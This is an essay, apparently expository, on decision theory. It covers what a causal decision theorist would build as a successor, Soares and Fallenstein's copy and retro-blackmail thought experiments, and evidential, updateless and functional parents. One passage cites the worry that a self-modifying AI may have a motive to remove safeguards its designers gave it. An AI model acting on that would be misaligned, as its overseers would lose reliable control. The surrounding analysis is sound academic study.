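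The objection is still useful, because the exception earns only $1,000 while a million dollars is at stake elsewhere. If the exception costs more than $1,000 to write, she will leave it out. If she cannot write it at all and must choose between a successor that always one-boxes and one that always two-boxes, constant one-boxing is better by $978,000, even on the causal reckoning. If the successor would mistake the 8am scan for an old one with probability e, the exception has an expected cost of e × $979,000 in the later problem, which is more than it earns if e is above 1/979. A parent with imprecise tools may therefore build a constant one-boxer for purely causal reasons, and if the 6am predictor foresaw this, her successor will find that predictor's box full as well. CDT, as usually stated, does not specify how closely the parent can control what the successor does in each case.

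### When the predictor may look again

The objection would succeed if creating the successor made the 6am predictor revise his forecast. Some people who find it natural for a CDT parent to build a constant one-boxer may be picturing a predictor who keeps his forecast up to date and fills the box based on the latest version. In that case, the successor's design does cause the box to be full. This is consistent with the derivation, because the forecast then rests on a scan made after 7am and the problem was never underway for the successor.

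Even a small chance of a second look is enough. Let w be the probability that the 6am predictor examines the successor after all and relies on what he finds, and suppose that the successor won't learn whether he did. The parent is then like someone who buys a binding device without knowing whether the scan is over, and the causal advantage of one-boxing in his problem is:

w × $980,000 − $1,000

This is positive when w is above 1/980, or about 0.1%. The parent should therefore build a successor that one-boxes in his problem too, unless she is about 99.9% sure that he will not look again.

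The same calculation applies if the predictor looks only once but the successor doesn't know when. If w is the probability that he looked after 7am, one-boxing is the better policy whenever w is above 1/980. A successor that often has to guess the date will therefore one-box nearly everywhere, and an onlooker might struggle to tell it from an FDT agent.

That result depends on the transparent box holding so little. If it held $500,000, one-boxing would have the advantage only when w exceeded 0.51, meaning the successor thought the scan more likely than not to have come after its design. Son-of-CDT and FDT choose differently most often when the amounts in the two boxes are close or when the date of the scan is well documented.

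### Environments that reward more than choices

The predictors so far have responded only to which boxes the successor takes. Arbital describes two characters who respond instead to how an agent decides. Omicron hits CDT agents on the head with a sledgehammer whatever they choose. Upsilon fills the opaque box only for agents who decide between "one-boxing" and "two-boxing" by picking whichever comes first alphabetically, and leaves it empty for anyone who one-boxes for another reason.

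Arbital uses Omicron and Upsilon to discuss which problems are fair tests of a decision theory. Fairness doesn't matter to a parent choosing her successor's design at 7am. If she expects Omicron to inspect her successor at 8am, she has a reason to replace CDT with something else, even if no one will ever offer the successor a box. If she expects Upsilon, she should build a successor that chooses between one-boxing and two-boxing by alphabetical order. An FDT agent would get nothing from Upsilon, because it one-boxes for a different reason. The hammer blow and the contents of Upsilon's box are ordinary effects of the successor's design, so the causal formula counts them like any others. If either inspection took place at 6am, she can't affect it and ignores the inspector.

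Bargaining also shows how much the best design depends on the other agents present. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division of $10 and the other accepts or rejects it. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. A causal reasoner in the second role accepts $1, because $1 is better than nothing. Arbital argues that an LDT agent playing against a CDT agent will end up with $9 in either role when each knows the other's code. As the responder, the LDT agent can adopt a policy of refusing anything less than $9. The CDT agent treats this policy as a fact about its environment and offers $9.

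Suppose son-of-CDT is the proposer. If the responder adopted its policy at 6am, after foreseeing what the parent would build, the successor treats that policy as fixed because it predates the cut-off time, and keeps $1. If the responder will instead study the successor at 8am before deciding what to demand, the parent has a reason to build a successor that never offers more than $5, provided that the responder will settle for $5 on discovering this. But if the responder resolved before 7am to keep demanding $9 however stubborn the successor turned out to be, a stubborn successor would get nothing, so the parent builds one that offers $9. The best design therefore depends on what the responder has already resolved to do, which is a fact about the responder and not a matter of decision theory.

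This has led to disagreement about whether son-of-CDT is a definite procedure. Some hold that CDT agents would converge on much the same design, with FDT on one side of the cut-off time and CDT on the other, and that its properties are as clear as those of CDT itself. Others hold that it could be almost anything, because the best program to run depends on which rivals and admirers will read it. The second view is correct by definition, since son-of-CDT is whatever the parent would build. The cut-off description is a result that holds in environments where others respond only to what the successor does or would do. It seems a good approximation when the others are traders and negotiators, who mostly want to know how someone will behave. Where others respond to a program's origins or inner workings, the parent has to account for that too.

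### The missing theorem

No one appears to have published a general proof of what a CDT agent would build. Arbital presents the formula about 7am as what logical decision theorists "in general" think the procedure works out to. The argument above for separate Newcomb problems is a proof, but a narrow one. It assumes that the winnings add up, that the parent can dictate what the successor does in each problem, that the successor knows when each predictor looked, and that no one rewards or punishes the successor for anything except its choices.

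A general theorem would have to relax these assumptions, and some of them are hard to relax. For example, several parents may be designing successors at the same time, each trying to anticipate the others, so the best design for each depends on what the rest will do. The result also refers to FDT, which doesn't yet have a complete definition. An FDT agent has to work out what would follow if its procedure had a different output from its actual one. This means supposing that a piece of mathematics had come out differently, and Arbital acknowledges that no one has a general algorithm for doing that. The right answer is easy to see in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor simply models the successor, but in other cases "FDT after 7am" describes the kind of procedure the parent would want without fully specifying one.

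The literature contains worked cases, including the 6am problem. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) adds another, in which a CDT agent that is free to rewrite itself still pays a blackmailer who studied it beforehand.

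## The 2015 argument from copies and blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein came to the subject of successors indirectly. They wanted a definition of a good decision that was exact enough for designers of very capable AI systems to check a practical procedure against it, and they spend much of their paper arguing that neither EDT nor CDT provides one. In the third section, they ask whether designers need the definition at all. An intelligent system has reasons to improve how it makes decisions, and choosing a decision procedure is itself a decision problem, as Skyrms observed. A designer might therefore start with a system that uses CDT and let it find and fix the faults by rewriting itself.

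Soares and Fallenstein grant that this would fix a good deal, because a CDT agent that foresees trouble will stop using CDT, but they deny that the agent would end up with a satisfactory procedure. They add that asking the system to work out which decision theory its designers would have wanted does not avoid the difficulty, since the designers would have to trust it to make at least that decision well. Demski, in *Understanding Trust*, raises a similar worry about safeguards. A system may start out with a desirable property and later have a motive to remove it, so designers need to know which properties persist when an agent can change itself.

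### Two chances to rewrite

The argument begins with a Prisoner's Dilemma between an agent and an exact copy of it. These are the agent's payoffs:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

If p is the agent's probability that the copy will cooperate, a causal reasoner in the middle of the game expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting. It defects, the copy does the same, and each gets 1 instead of the 2 they would have got by both cooperating.

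Soares and Fallenstein let the agent modify itself both before and after it is copied. At t=1 the agent may rewrite itself. At t=2 someone copies it. At t=3 the agent and the copy may separately rewrite themselves. At t=4 the two play.

At t=1, CDT recommends that the agent rewrite itself. If the agent leaves itself alone, its copy will also be a causal reasoner, both will defect, and the agent will get 1. If it turns itself into a cooperator, its copy will cooperate too, and the agent will get 2. CDT counts the extra point because the rewrite causes the copy to cooperate.

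Suppose the agent doesn't rewrite itself at t=1. At t=3 it can still become a cooperator, but the copy now exists, and nothing the agent does to its own code will change the copy's. With p fixed, the rewrite would lower the agent's payoff from 2p + 1 to 2p, whereas at t=1 it would have raised the payoff by a point. The agent therefore declines, the copy declines for the same reason, and they get 1 each. Soares and Fallenstein object that the agent has neglected the logical fact that both players run the same code in the same position, so if either rewrites itself, both will.

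A rewrite at t=1 is useful only if it also keeps the agent from turning back into a defector at t=3.

### The optimization target

The agent prefers 3 to 2, 2 to 1 and 1 to 0 throughout the period from t=1 to t=3, and it has known the timetable from the start. A defender of CDT therefore cannot attribute the problem to changing preferences.

Soares and Fallenstein infer that an agent's preferences and the instruction to maximize expected utility do not determine which act is best. The agent also needs a method for working out what would happen if it took each act, including those it will not take. They call these suppositions counterfactuals, and they call preferences combined with a method for constructing counterfactuals an *optimization target*.

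When a CDT agent considers an act, its counterfactuals vary only what the act can affect, and an act can affect less as time passes. At t=1 the agent can vary the copy's code, but by t=3 it holds that code fixed. It therefore evaluates the same utility function over a different set of hypothetical worlds and picks a different act. In the paper's terms, CDT's optimization target drifts.

At t=1, the agent can foresee that at t=3 it would choose whatever was best by the later target, and that this choice is a mistake by its present target. It will give something up to prevent the drift, which is how Soares and Fallenstein understand Burgess's advice to commit oneself in time. The agent does this by installing the decision procedure son-of-CDT.

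The CDT agent acts to keep its target fixed but has no reason to look for a better one, so a designer who hoped to leave that search to the agent will be disappointed. Its successor still does badly in problems that were already underway when it was created. Soares and Fallenstein argue against treating these losses as tolerable. Nobody can go back and add dilemmas to the past, but they use a case of blackmail to show how someone with the agent's original code can do very nearly that.

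### Ordinary blackmail

An artificial agent has grown rich on the stock market. An AI researcher, known for his honesty and his skill at predicting what AI systems will do, acquires its source code. He has written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost him and the agent at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus lies dormant for 24 hours, and it can be stopped only if the agent pays him $100 million in that time. If he releases it, he will send the agent proof of the release and demand the money. He is very averse to risk, so he will release the virus only if he is quite sure that the agent will pay.

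When the demand arrives, a CDT agent compares a loss of $100 million with a loss of at least $150 million, and pays. The researcher released the virus because he saw in the agent's code that it would pay. He would not have released it if he had seen that the agent would refuse. Soares and Fallenstein call this *counterfactual blackmail*. It is a Newcomb-like problem in which the released virus corresponds to the empty box.

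The forum post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* treats it as common ground, even among people who disagree about how to respond to the demand, that anyone who can commit in advance to refusing this kind of blackmailer should do so. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, mechanical blackmail, an agent that would refuse also avoids the threat. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* lists blackmail among the standard examples where it would be better to be irrational, but he thinks that someone already facing the threat should pay.

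A self-modifying CDT agent can protect itself from ordinary blackmail if it has enough warning. If it modifies itself to refuse blackmail before the researcher acquires its code, he will read the new code and leave the agent alone, which saves it $100 million.

### Retro blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein change two details to create *retro blackmail*. The researcher now has the agent's original source code, and the agent has a chance to modify itself after he obtains that code but before he decides about the virus. Both know this, and he accounts for the possible modification in his prediction. The damage, the ransom and his aversion to risk are unchanged.

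The modification is a patch that would make the agent refuse all such demands, which looks like an obvious improvement. The researcher could work out from the original code whether the agent was going to patch itself and refuse, or go without the patch and pay. If it was going to refuse, he would keep the virus to himself.

Soares and Fallenstein write a speech in which a CDT agent explains why it still rejects the patch. The researcher's forecast depends on a modelled copy of the agent, which starts from the original code and faces the same choice about the patch. The agent's choice has no effect on the copy's. If the copy takes the patch, the researcher will expect a refusal and no virus will appear, whatever the agent does. If the copy rejects the patch, the virus will appear whatever the agent does, and paying will then cost less than refusing.

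| | Modelled copy takes the patch | Modelled copy avoids the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the patch | $0 | −$150 million |
| Agent avoids the patch | $0 | −$100 million |

So the patch never helps and may cost $50 million.

A second speech gives the reasoning that Soares and Fallenstein would like to formalize. The modelled copy has the same code as the agent and faces the same choice, so it will reach the same conclusion. The agent will therefore lose nothing if it takes the patch and $100 million if it avoids the patch, so it should take it.

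The two speeches differ over the cells of the table in which the agent and its copy choose differently. A causal reasoner may be quite sure that the copy will do as it does. It consults those cells only because they describe what would happen if its own choice were different and everything causally separate from that choice stayed the same. Soares and Fallenstein answer that such situations are impossible, since a single program cannot give two outputs from the same input, and they think that a calculation that relies on impossible situations will pick the wrong act.

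In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing pays $1,000 more in both columns of the table, whereas avoiding the patch pays more in only one. A CDT agent that was certain its modelled copy would take the patch would have no reason to avoid it. But the slightest doubt about the copy, or the smallest installation cost, would make the agent avoid the patch.

### The price of staying unpatched

Suppose the agent's programmers mean to install the patch unless it pays them not to. How much would a CDT agent offer? Write c for its probability that the modelled copy will avoid the patch. It then expects to lose c × $150 million with the patch and c × $100 million without it, so by its own reckoning the patch costs:

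c × $150 million − c × $100 million = c × $50 million

If the agent is certain that the copy will avoid the patch, c is 1 and the agent will pay any sum below $50 million. Soares and Fallenstein's figure is $49 million, which the agent believes would still leave it $1 million better off.

The agent naturally becomes more certain about the copy as it reflects. While it is undecided, it might put c at 0.5 and value its freedom from the patch at $25 million. Once it has worked through the table, it knows that it will avoid the patch and that the copy reasons the same way. So c rises towards 1, and the agent becomes more reluctant to accept the patch the longer it thinks.

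An agent that acts on this pays its programmers $49 million to stay unpatched. The researcher has foreseen this, so he releases the virus, and the agent pays him $100 million. It loses $149 million in total, but it counts this as saving $1 million because it believes the virus was coming anyway. An agent whose original code led it to accept the patch would have lost nothing.

### Before anyone has read the code

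Soares and Fallenstein also make the stronger claim that a CDT agent would reject the patch even if it could install it *before* the researcher obtained the code. This is surprising because a causal reasoner will normally give up a great deal to bind itself before a predictor examines it.

This is because the researcher will read the agent's original code. In ordinary blackmail he reads the code as it stands at the time, so he sees any earlier patch. Suppose instead that next year he will steal a file containing the code the agent started with. If the agent patches itself today, the file will stay the same, and so will everything he computes from it. Although he won't scan the file until next year, its contents are already fixed, so the problem is underway for any successor the agent could design. Arbital's example of a saved backup has the same form, except that the stolen file dates from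 the agent's first moment, so no rewrite can precede it.

In the forum thread *Why isn't the following decision theory optimal*, a participant whom others address as an author of the paper repeats the claim. A second participant restates it this way. If the researcher is going to obtain the agent's state as it was at t=0, a commitment made at t=1 cannot appear in that state, even if the researcher has not obtained it yet. The second participant accepts that a CDT agent would then see no point in committing.

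A file of this kind makes old dilemmas easy to produce. As long as the file exists, anyone who acquires it can confront the agent with a prediction that the agent treats as beyond its control, so getting rid of one blackmailer does not stop the next. The agent's successors will be no harder to exploit, since they inherit its view of what is fixed.

A CDT agent can defend itself, but only by affecting what the researcher will read. If it expected him to find the file, it would pay nearly $100 million to have someone destroy the file first, because without the code he could not be sure enough that the agent would pay to release the virus. If it could secretly alter the file so that the code described an agent that refuses to pay, it would do that too, but it would not make the same change to itself.

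Such dilemmas are less of a problem for people than for programs. A footnote in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* points out that when a person first resolves to act as she would have committed herself to act, almost certainly nobody has been predicting her earlier self in enough detail to matter. There is no file of her original code, whereas a program's developers may well have kept the program's.

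### How good the predictor has to be

Soares and Fallenstein assume for simplicity that the researcher makes no mistakes once he has the code. Suppose instead that he predicts correctly with probability r, whether the agent would pay or refuse, and releases the virus whenever he predicts payment. An agent that would pay then expects to lose r × $100 million, and one that would refuse expects to lose (1 − r) × $150 million. Refusers lose less on average when r is above 0.6.

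| Accuracy of prediction | Expected loss if it would pay | Expected loss if it would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | $99 million | $1.5 million |
| 90% | $90 million | $15 million |
| 75% | $75 million | $37.5 million |
| 60% | $60 million | $60 million |

Paying therefore remains disadvantageous even when prediction is quite poor. A CDT agent objects to the patch however inaccurate the predictor is, because its objection depends only on its inability to influence the forecast. If it expects the virus with probability d, the patch has an expected cost of d × $50 million. With a 90% predictor, an agent that knows it would pay sets d at 0.9 and would spend up to $45 million to stay unpatched.

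A patched agent can still face the blackmailer, contrary to the second speech's conclusion that it never would. If the predictor is 90% accurate, one patched agent in ten receives the demand, refuses it and loses $150 million.

Weak prediction would also discourage the researcher. He gains $100 million if the agent pays and loses $150 million if it refuses, so even someone indifferent to risk would go ahead only if the agent were more than 60% likely to pay. A very cautious researcher needs much better odds, and without them he leaves every agent alone, including those that would have paid. The story makes him an excellent predictor mainly to explain why he acts at all. This is not a demanding assumption when he faces a CDT agent, because he does not have to simulate it in detail. He only has to know that it began as a CDT agent with the ability to rewrite itself, and he can then work out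 from the table of outcomes that it will avoid the patch and pay.

The copying case leaves less room for error. Suppose the second player does the same as the agent with probability m and the opposite otherwise. A cooperator's expected payoff is 2m and a defector's is 3 − 2m, so cooperation is better only if m is above 0.75. Soares and Fallenstein say that it still seems prudent to cooperate with an opponent who matches you 90% of the time, which gives expected payoffs of 1.8 for cooperating and 1.2 for defecting. A causal reasoner would rewrite itself at t=1 if it expected the copying to be more than 75% faithful, but would refuse to at t=3 however faithful the copying had been.

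Real near-copies may not match as well as that. *Can you control the past* says that even small psychological differences could make two players diverge quickly if they were only playing around, and that the case for cooperating is strongest when they move in lockstep. It adds that in a real choice, the correlation that matters is the one under the real incentives. Soares and Fallenstein also acknowledge that they have no general account of what follows about an imperfect model of an agent if one supposes that the agent chose differently.

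*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* describes a case in which an imperfect predictor can profit from causal reasoners. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both believe her prediction is 75% accurate, and he cannot randomize in a way she can't foresee. At most one box is empty, so the buyer's probabilities of finding money in each must add up to at least 1. At least one box therefore has a probability of one half or more, which makes it worth at least $1.50 to a causal reasoner, so he buys it. But whichever box he buys holds money only a quarter of the time, so it is worth 75 cents on average and he loses an average of 25 cents. A successor he designed today would still buy, because she made her prediction yesterday.

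### Why the blackmailer is honest

The researcher's reputation for honesty helps him more than it helps his victim. Let h be the probability that he would let the payment stop the virus. The agent expects to lose $100 million plus (1 − h) × $150 million if it pays, and $150 million if it refuses, so a CDT agent pays only when h is above two-thirds. If the researcher were a known cheat, the agent would refuse for ordinary causal reasons, and he would foresee this and not release the virus.

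The case also leaves out any effect the agent's answer might have on what other people learn. Soares and Fallenstein need this restriction because a CDT agent might find refusing worth the extra $50 million if several would-be blackmailers were watching and a refusal would persuade them to give up.

### Whether the copy is independent

The most important assumption is that the agent's choice and the modelled copy's choice are causally independent. In the usual causal graph, arrows run from the original code to both the researcher's model and the agent's later decision. To evaluate a decision, CDT cuts the arrows into it, sets the decision by hand and follows the arrows out, none of which reaches the researcher's model. Soares and Fallenstein admit that CDT has no settled rule for drawing such graphs or for deciding which parts of a machine count as its action, and they qualify their claim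 that c could be 1 accordingly. If the graph instead showed the program's output as a single node with arrows to both the model and the agent's behavior, the same method would recommend the patch. But that graph adds logical connections to causal ones, and they present using it as a replacement for CDT.

Independence also fails if the researcher might check the agent's current code. Let w be the probability that he checks it and relies on what he finds. The patch then saves $100 million with probability w and costs $50 million otherwise, so a CDT agent that is certain its modelled copy will avoid the patch takes the patch when w is above one-third. In Newcomb's problem, a chance of one in 980 was enough because the agent risked only $1,000. The calculation would change again if the agent could not tell whether it was itself the modelled copy.

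In some cases the researcher's prediction is independent of the patch, and the causal reasoner is right about the patch. Suppose the programmers install it on a whim after the theft, and nothing in the original code indicates that they will. The researcher predicts payment and releases the virus, and the patched agent refuses to pay and loses $150 million instead of $100 million. The patch protects an agent only if someone who reads the original code can foresee the patch.

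*Why isn't the following decision theory optimal* overlooks this. It recommends doing whatever a CDT agent would have wished to commit itself to beforehand, and claims that an agent that somehow came to follow this rule would choose correctly in retro blackmail even if the researcher held its older CDT code. The agent would refuse to pay. But if the older code gave no sign that the agent would adopt the rule, the researcher would already have released the virus, and refusing would cost the agent $50 million more than paying. To keep an agent safe from retro blackmail, its designers have to build the refusal into the first version, or at least something that would lead the agent to adopt it.

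## Successors built by agents that follow other decision theories

A parent who follows causal decision theory does not build her successor to one-box when the forecast came from an old scan, because she believes the forecast would have been the same whatever she built. A parent who does build a one-boxer for such cases must think that the forecast varies with her design in a way that matters to her choice, even though the design comes too late to cause it. Evidential, updateless and functional decision theory each offer an explanation of this connection. Their recommendations differ if the parent has already seen inside the box, or if the predictor relied on something other than a model of her.

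### The evidential parent

At 7am, an evidential parent chooses a design for the successor that will face two predictors, one who examined her at 6am and one who will examine the successor at 8am. She scores designs with the formula she would use for boxes, which Yudkowsky and Soares write so that it includes her observations:

EU(D) = Σ P(s | D, x) · U(D, s)

D is a design, s is a state of the world, and x is everything she has observed so far.

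Suppose the evidential parent has not looked in the 6am predictor's box. The box is 99% likely to be full if she builds a successor that one-boxes on his problem, and 1% likely if she builds one that two-boxes. Her expected takings are therefore $1,980,000 with a constant one-boxer and $1,001,000 with the split design, which one-boxes only on the 8am scan. The causal parent could calculate the same figures but did not rank designs by them. The evidential parent does, so she builds the constant one-boxer. She treats building it as favorable evidence about what the predictor found in her an hour ago, not as a way to put money in the box.

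Now suppose she looked in the box at 6:30 and saw the million. Her observations x include the box being full, so P(full | D, x) is 1 for every design. A successor that two-boxes on this problem will therefore collect $1,000 more than one that one-boxes. The same is true if she saw an empty box, so in both cases she builds the split design, as the causal parent does.

A causal parent treats a forecast as settled once she can no longer affect it, whereas an evidential parent treats it as settled once she has learned what it was. If a predictor filled a box a century ago and nobody has opened it, a causal parent will build a successor that two-boxes on it, and an evidential parent will build one that one-boxes. Few authors have discussed the evidential parent. Soares and Fallenstein say only that EDT "suffers from similar instability under self-modification, for similar reasons". They don't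 work out what she would build, but we can derive it from the formula.

She has to be very sure of the contents before she changes her design. Suppose a friend who is right 999 times in 1,000 tells her that the box is full. The chance that it is full is then about 99.999% if she builds a one-boxer and about 91% if she builds a two-boxer. That difference still makes the one-boxer worth about $89,000 more. She would switch to a two-boxer only if her evidence favored a full box by about 99,000 to 1.

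Looking in the box before choosing a design is therefore bad for an evidential parent. If she looks, she will build a successor that two-boxes on the 6am problem, and she can expect $11,000. If she doesn't look, she can expect $990,000, so she would pay up to $979,000 to keep the box shut until she has finished. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Soares note that an evidential reasoner would pay for a blindfold if both boxes were transparent.

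A successor that follows EDT might see what is in the box before choosing. If it does, it will take both boxes, and the 6am predictor will have foreseen this. A successor that leaves the thousand dollars whatever it sees can expect $990,000. An EDT parent who hasn't looked will therefore build a successor that doesn't follow EDT, just as a CDT parent builds one that doesn't follow CDT. Her successor will treat as settled only what she knew at 7am, and she wants its own successors to do the same.

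This dividing line can also cost her money in a case that is no problem for a causal parent. In Soares and Fallenstein's *evidential blackmail*, an agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether the scandal is real and predicts whether the agent would pay him $100 million if it received a certain message. He sends the message if there is no scandal and he predicts the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and he predicts it would refuse. In the message, he explains all this and asks for the money.

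Before any message arrives, an evidential parent can compare a successor that would pay with one that would refuse. With a perfect predictor, the expected losses are:

Would pay: 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million

Would refuse: 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million

Before receiving the message, an evidential parent builds a successor that refuses to pay. After receiving it, she prefers a successor that pays, because refusing means there is certainly a scandal, which costs $150 million, while paying means there is none and costs only $100 million. Both before and after the message, a causal parent builds a successor that refuses, because paying has no effect on the scandal.

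The evidential parent must also be unsure what she will build. The formula is undefined for a design she is certain not to choose, because it would have to condition on an event of probability zero. Yudkowsky and Soares credit Wolfgang Spohn with observing in 1977 that extreme enough beliefs about her own choice can make an evidential reasoner do anything. Slight doubt may not be enough. If she thinks only damage from a cosmic ray would lead her to build a one-boxer, building one is evidence of that damage, and she may avoid it for that reason.

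### Choosing a policy

Updateless decision theory (UDT) comes from Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Soares and Fallenstein separate it into two ideas, of which the first is *policy selection*: choosing a whole map from observations to acts, then acting on it. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, scores each map f as follows:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

Here E is a possible history of the world, U(E) is its value, and M(f, E) is the probability the agent gives to E if it follows f. The agent finds the map f with the highest total before taking any input into account. When an input arrives, it looks up the output that the map prescribes. Dai's first version chose the output for each input separately, and he introduced the choice of a whole map in a February 2010 post.

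The formula doesn't specify how to calculate M. Suppose the agent does so causally, as a CDT agent would, and in ordinary blackmail judges policies from a time before the researcher obtains its code. A policy of refusing then causes him to keep the virus to himself. The agent therefore adopts that policy and would refuse even if the demand arrived, whereas a CDT agent choosing at that point would pay.

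In retro blackmail, however, the researcher predicts from the agent's original code, and Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a causal reasoner still pays even if it selects policies instead of acts. It treats the forecast as fixed when it compares policies, just as it does when it compares acts, so it expects that a policy of refusing can only add to its losses. In the boxes example, a causal reasoner that selects policies at 7am arrives at son-of-CDT.

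### Adding logical dependence

UDT's second idea concerns what the agent supposes would change if it chose differently. Dai asks the reader to imagine being a program S that receives an input X and must return an output. If S returned something else, every program that runs S on X would behave differently. So would any program that runs S′, a different subroutine that always gives the same answer as S. This is *logical dependence*, the link between two things that give the same result because both compute, or accurately model, the same procedure. Dai also gives examples of partial dependence, such as an S′ that matches S only on some inputs or returns only the first bit of S's answer.

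In retro blackmail, the researcher's model of the agent produces the same decision as the agent itself, so if the agent's policy is to refuse, the researcher never releases the virus. Refusing is therefore the better policy, even though the researcher obtained the agent's code before the agent chose.

Soares and Fallenstein show this with a version of UDT that searches for proofs. The agent lists the possible outcomes from best to worst: no loss, a loss of $100 million and a loss of $150 million. Starting with the best, it looks for a proof that one of its policies would lead to that outcome. It finds a proof that refusing leads to no loss, because the researcher's model would refuse too, but finds no such proof for paying, so it refuses. It does this without needing to install a patch, and in their example it has no chance to modify itself after the theft.

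Recognizing logical dependence isn't enough to make an agent refuse to pay once the demand has arrived. An agent may recognize that the researcher models its procedure, but if it updates on seeing the virus and then treats it as a fact, it will pay because paying is now the smaller loss. The table shows what each combination does, assuming that the agent judges policies from a time after the old scan but before the researcher in ordinary blackmail obtains the code.

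| | Ordinary blackmail, after the demand | Retro blackmail, after the demand | Old scan, box still closed | Old scan, box seen to be full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither idea (CDT) | Pays | Pays | Two-boxes | Two-boxes |
| Policy selection only | Refuses | Pays | Two-boxes | Two-boxes |
| Logical dependence only | Pays | Pays | One-boxes | Two-boxes |
| Both ideas (UDT) | Refuses | Refuses | One-boxes | One-boxes |

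### A functional parent at 7am

Functional decision theory gives the same answers as UDT in these four cases. Yudkowsky and Soares write its rule as the choice of the act a with the highest value of:

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

V is the payoff and E is its expected value. FDT(P, G, x) is the output of the agent's procedure, given the agent's beliefs P, observations x and a graph G of what depends on what. The operator *do* sets that output to the action a and recalculates everything that depends on it. CDT uses the same operator but applies it to the agent's physical act, so only the effects of the act change. Under FDT, a predictor's forecast also changes if the predictor modelled the procedure.

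Suppose a parent follows this rule at 7am, and the 6am predictor made his forecast by modelling how she would choose a design. When she imagines her procedure producing a constant one-boxer, she imagines a matching forecast and a box that is 99% likely to be full. When she imagines it producing the split design, she imagines a box that is probably empty. She values the constant one-boxer at $1,980,000 and the split design at $1,001,000, as the evidential parent did, so she builds the constant one-boxer. She can do this by leaving herself unchanged, since she already one-boxes on both scans.

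The functional parent differs from the evidential parent if she has looked inside the box. Suppose the predictor fills it only if he expects that she would build a one-boxer after seeing it full. If her procedure does this, the box is full 99% of the time and the successor collects $1,000,000. Otherwise she sees an empty box and builds a successor that takes the $1,000, so the expected total is $990,010. If her procedure instead builds a two-boxer after seeing a full box, the expected total is $11,000. She therefore builds the one-boxer even after seeing the million.

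A functional parent also ignores some correlations that an evidential parent counts. Suppose that the 6am predictor used a blood test for a gene common among people who build one-boxers, and never modelled the parent or her successor. An evidential parent who knows only the statistics will build a one-boxer, because doing so is evidence that she has the gene. A functional parent will build a successor that takes both boxes, because the test result would have been the same whatever her procedure produced. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to calculators. Two working calculators given the same sum must give the same answer, but if both happen to be pink, the color of one does not depend on the color of the other.

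The example may be unfair to EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar puzzle, in which a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, and say that the correlation would disappear if everyone followed EDT. Likewise, if all the parents were evidential reasoners who knew the same facts, they would all build one-boxers with or without the gene, and the blood test would predict nothing.

Spohn reached one-boxing independently, and Soares and Fallenstein credit both him and Yudkowsky with the idea behind logical dependence. In a 2012 paper, Spohn argued that causal decision theorists should one-box if they use what he called reflexive decision models, which include the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions as causes of her act. The predictor responds to the same causes, so the forecast and the act are connected, and Spohn argued that a causal reasoner can take that connection into account.

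### When the forecast contains the successor

The 6am predictor examined the parent, but the successor makes the choice at 9am. If the predictor worked out what the parent would build, wrote out the resulting program and ran it on the problem, his forecast depends on the successor's procedure as well as the parent's. In that case, a successor that follows FDT will one-box.

A predictor can also forecast accurately without this much detail. Suppose he knows only that the parent follows CDT and that such parents build successors that two-box on old scans. He leaves the box empty, and he is right about almost every such parent. But suppose an accident during construction turns one successor into an FDT agent. The predictor did not model this agent's decision procedure, so his forecast would have been the same if the procedure had produced a different answer. Under FDT, the successor should therefore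 take both boxes.

A successor that follows FDT should therefore one-box only if the forecast depends on its procedure, or on an earlier procedure in the parent that led to it. A functional parent's successor meets this condition if the predictor modelled her, because the instruction to one-box comes from the procedure he modelled. A causal parent cannot make the old forecast depend on a procedure she writes an hour later. If she wrote FDT into her successor against her own judgment, whether it should one-box on the 6am scan would depend on whether the predictor had foreseen that she would do so.

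Decisions can sometimes be linked because the agents making them believe they are. *Anthropic Decision Theory*, a technical report on a relative of UDT, calls such links "self-confirming". For example, two parents who reason alike but not identically might each build a cooperator for a Prisoner's Dilemma because each believes that their designs will match. This requires both parties to respond to the belief, so it cannot link a parent to a predictor who has already made the prediction and never considered whether the parent would hold that belief.

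The dependence doesn't have to be perfect. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) shows that, in general, one-boxing has the higher evidential value if the predictor is more likely to expect two-boxing when the agent two-boxes than when she one-boxes, and the difference in probability is greater than the visible prize divided by the hidden one. With the usual prizes, the difference must exceed 0.001, which amounts to Lewis's threshold of 0.5005 for the predictor's average reliability.

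The test is harder to pass with some other prizes. In the simulations in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), one-boxing was the best policy only when the predictor was right more than 55% of the time, as one would expect if the visible prize were a tenth of the hidden one. The learning agents consistently chose the better policy both above and below this threshold when they had full information about the rewards.

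A long line of successors weakens the link. Suppose the predictor has to work out what the parent will build, then what her successor will build, and so on, with an independent 10% chance at each step of reversing his answer. Each step multiplies the difference in probability by 0.8. With the usual sums, one-boxing still has the higher evidential value after 30 steps, but not after 31. If the visible box held $500,000, that would be true only up to the third step. Successors that copy their parents faithfully are easier to predict, so an old forecast can remain relevant to them for much longer.

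A parent could also build a successor that chooses at random. If it two-boxes with probability p, and q(p) is the probability that the predictor then expects two-boxing, the expected payoff is:

$1,000 × p + $1,000,000 × (1 − q(p))

According to *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, the best successor depends on how fast q, the probability that the predictor fills the box, rises with p, the successor's probability of one-boxing. The successor should always one-box if q rises by more than 0.001 per unit of p over the whole range, and always two-box if it rises by less. If the rate is above 0.001 in some parts of the range and below it in others, the best successor may be one that randomizes. For example, if the predictor fills the box whenever one-boxing seems more likely than not, and measures p exactly, a successor that two-boxes slightly less than half the time would gain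 almost $500 more on average than one that always one-boxes.

### Supposing that a procedure gave a different answer

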